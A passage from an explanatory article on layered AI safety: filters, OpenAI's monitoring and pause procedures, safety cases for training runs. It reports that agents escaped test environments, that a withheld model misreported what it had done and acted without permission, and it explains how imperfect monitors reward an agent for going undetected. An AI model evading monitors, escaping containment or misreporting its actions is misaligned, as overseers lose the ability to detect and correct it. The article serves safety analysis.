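Such a check can come close to a perfect filter, because the rule is exact and the program has all the information it needs. It is weaker when each action is allowed but the combination is harmful. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer's file and to send email, but it should not email that file to a stranger.

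Monitoring is meant to catch such combinations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

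OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and must pause the activity if they cannot. A robot's filter has to check each movement before the robot makes it. OpenAI's process may take an hour, so it can limit the damage but may not prevent the first harmful action.

### When the policy works against the barrier

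The analogy with robots is weakest where a capable model can learn to get around the filter. A robot that keeps driving at a blocked hazard gains nothing if its filter is always right. When the filter is imperfect, training rewards the forbidden actions that get through. If a filter has a 99% chance of catching each forbidden action, independently of the others, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

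A penalty for blocked attempts can make trying unprofitable. If the forbidden result earns 10 and the monitor misses 1% of attempts, each attempt gains 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 on average, so a penalty of just over 0.1 per blocked attempt is enough. But if the agent learns to avoid detection half the time, the break-even penalty rises to 10. A robot with a perfect filter can avoid the penalty only by not proposing unsafe actions, whereas an agent with an imperfect monitor can also avoid it by going undetected.

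There is reason to keep some monitoring signals out of the reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports OpenAI's advice that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to omit signs of misconduct from its reasoning, where a monitor might otherwise find them. OpenAI still recommends penalising models for actions that exploit their test environments.

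In several incidents in 2026, agents escaped the environments where developers were testing or training them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

### OpenAI's position on training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea to training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or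 nuclear power.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes removing tasks that reward cheating. Containment includes testing the isolated environments with models from the training run itself. Monitoring includes logs that an agent cannot alter and a system that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment.

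In August OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment and was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards. By November it said that developers depend more on isolation and monitoring during training, when they cannot yet count on the model's alignment. It added that alignment and the controls built into the product matter more as the model gains wider access. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a further proposal to make the first industry-wide limit on capability depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

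### The burden on each layer

External safeguards are easier to maintain than a trained policy. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. With LARA, a developer can change the cost limit and recalculate the multiplier in minutes. An auditor can also test a classifier on its own and count what it misses and what it wrongly blocks, whereas a fine-tuned model has no separate safety component to test.

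If a model still seeks the forbidden result, safety depends entirely on the safeguards, which is the argument for training the model as well. Shen's models broke rules in 75% of restricted attempts when trained without a penalty and in 8.3% when trained with one. A check that misses one violation in 20 would reduce those rates to about 3.8% and 0.4%. The models trained with a penalty would still break rules about one-ninth as often, provided that their remaining violations were no harder to detect than those of the other models. They might be harder to detect if training had removed only the obvious ones.

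OpenAI's decision not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model is consistent with this argument. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi relays a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes acted without asking permission. OpenAI could have released the model and tried to contain these faults with stricter external checks.

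thezvi welcomes the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One proposed addition is to count an attempted violation as a misalignment incident even when a safeguard blocks it. A developer who counts only successful violations could mistake a well-guarded model for a well-behaved one, and would learn the difference only when a safeguard failed.
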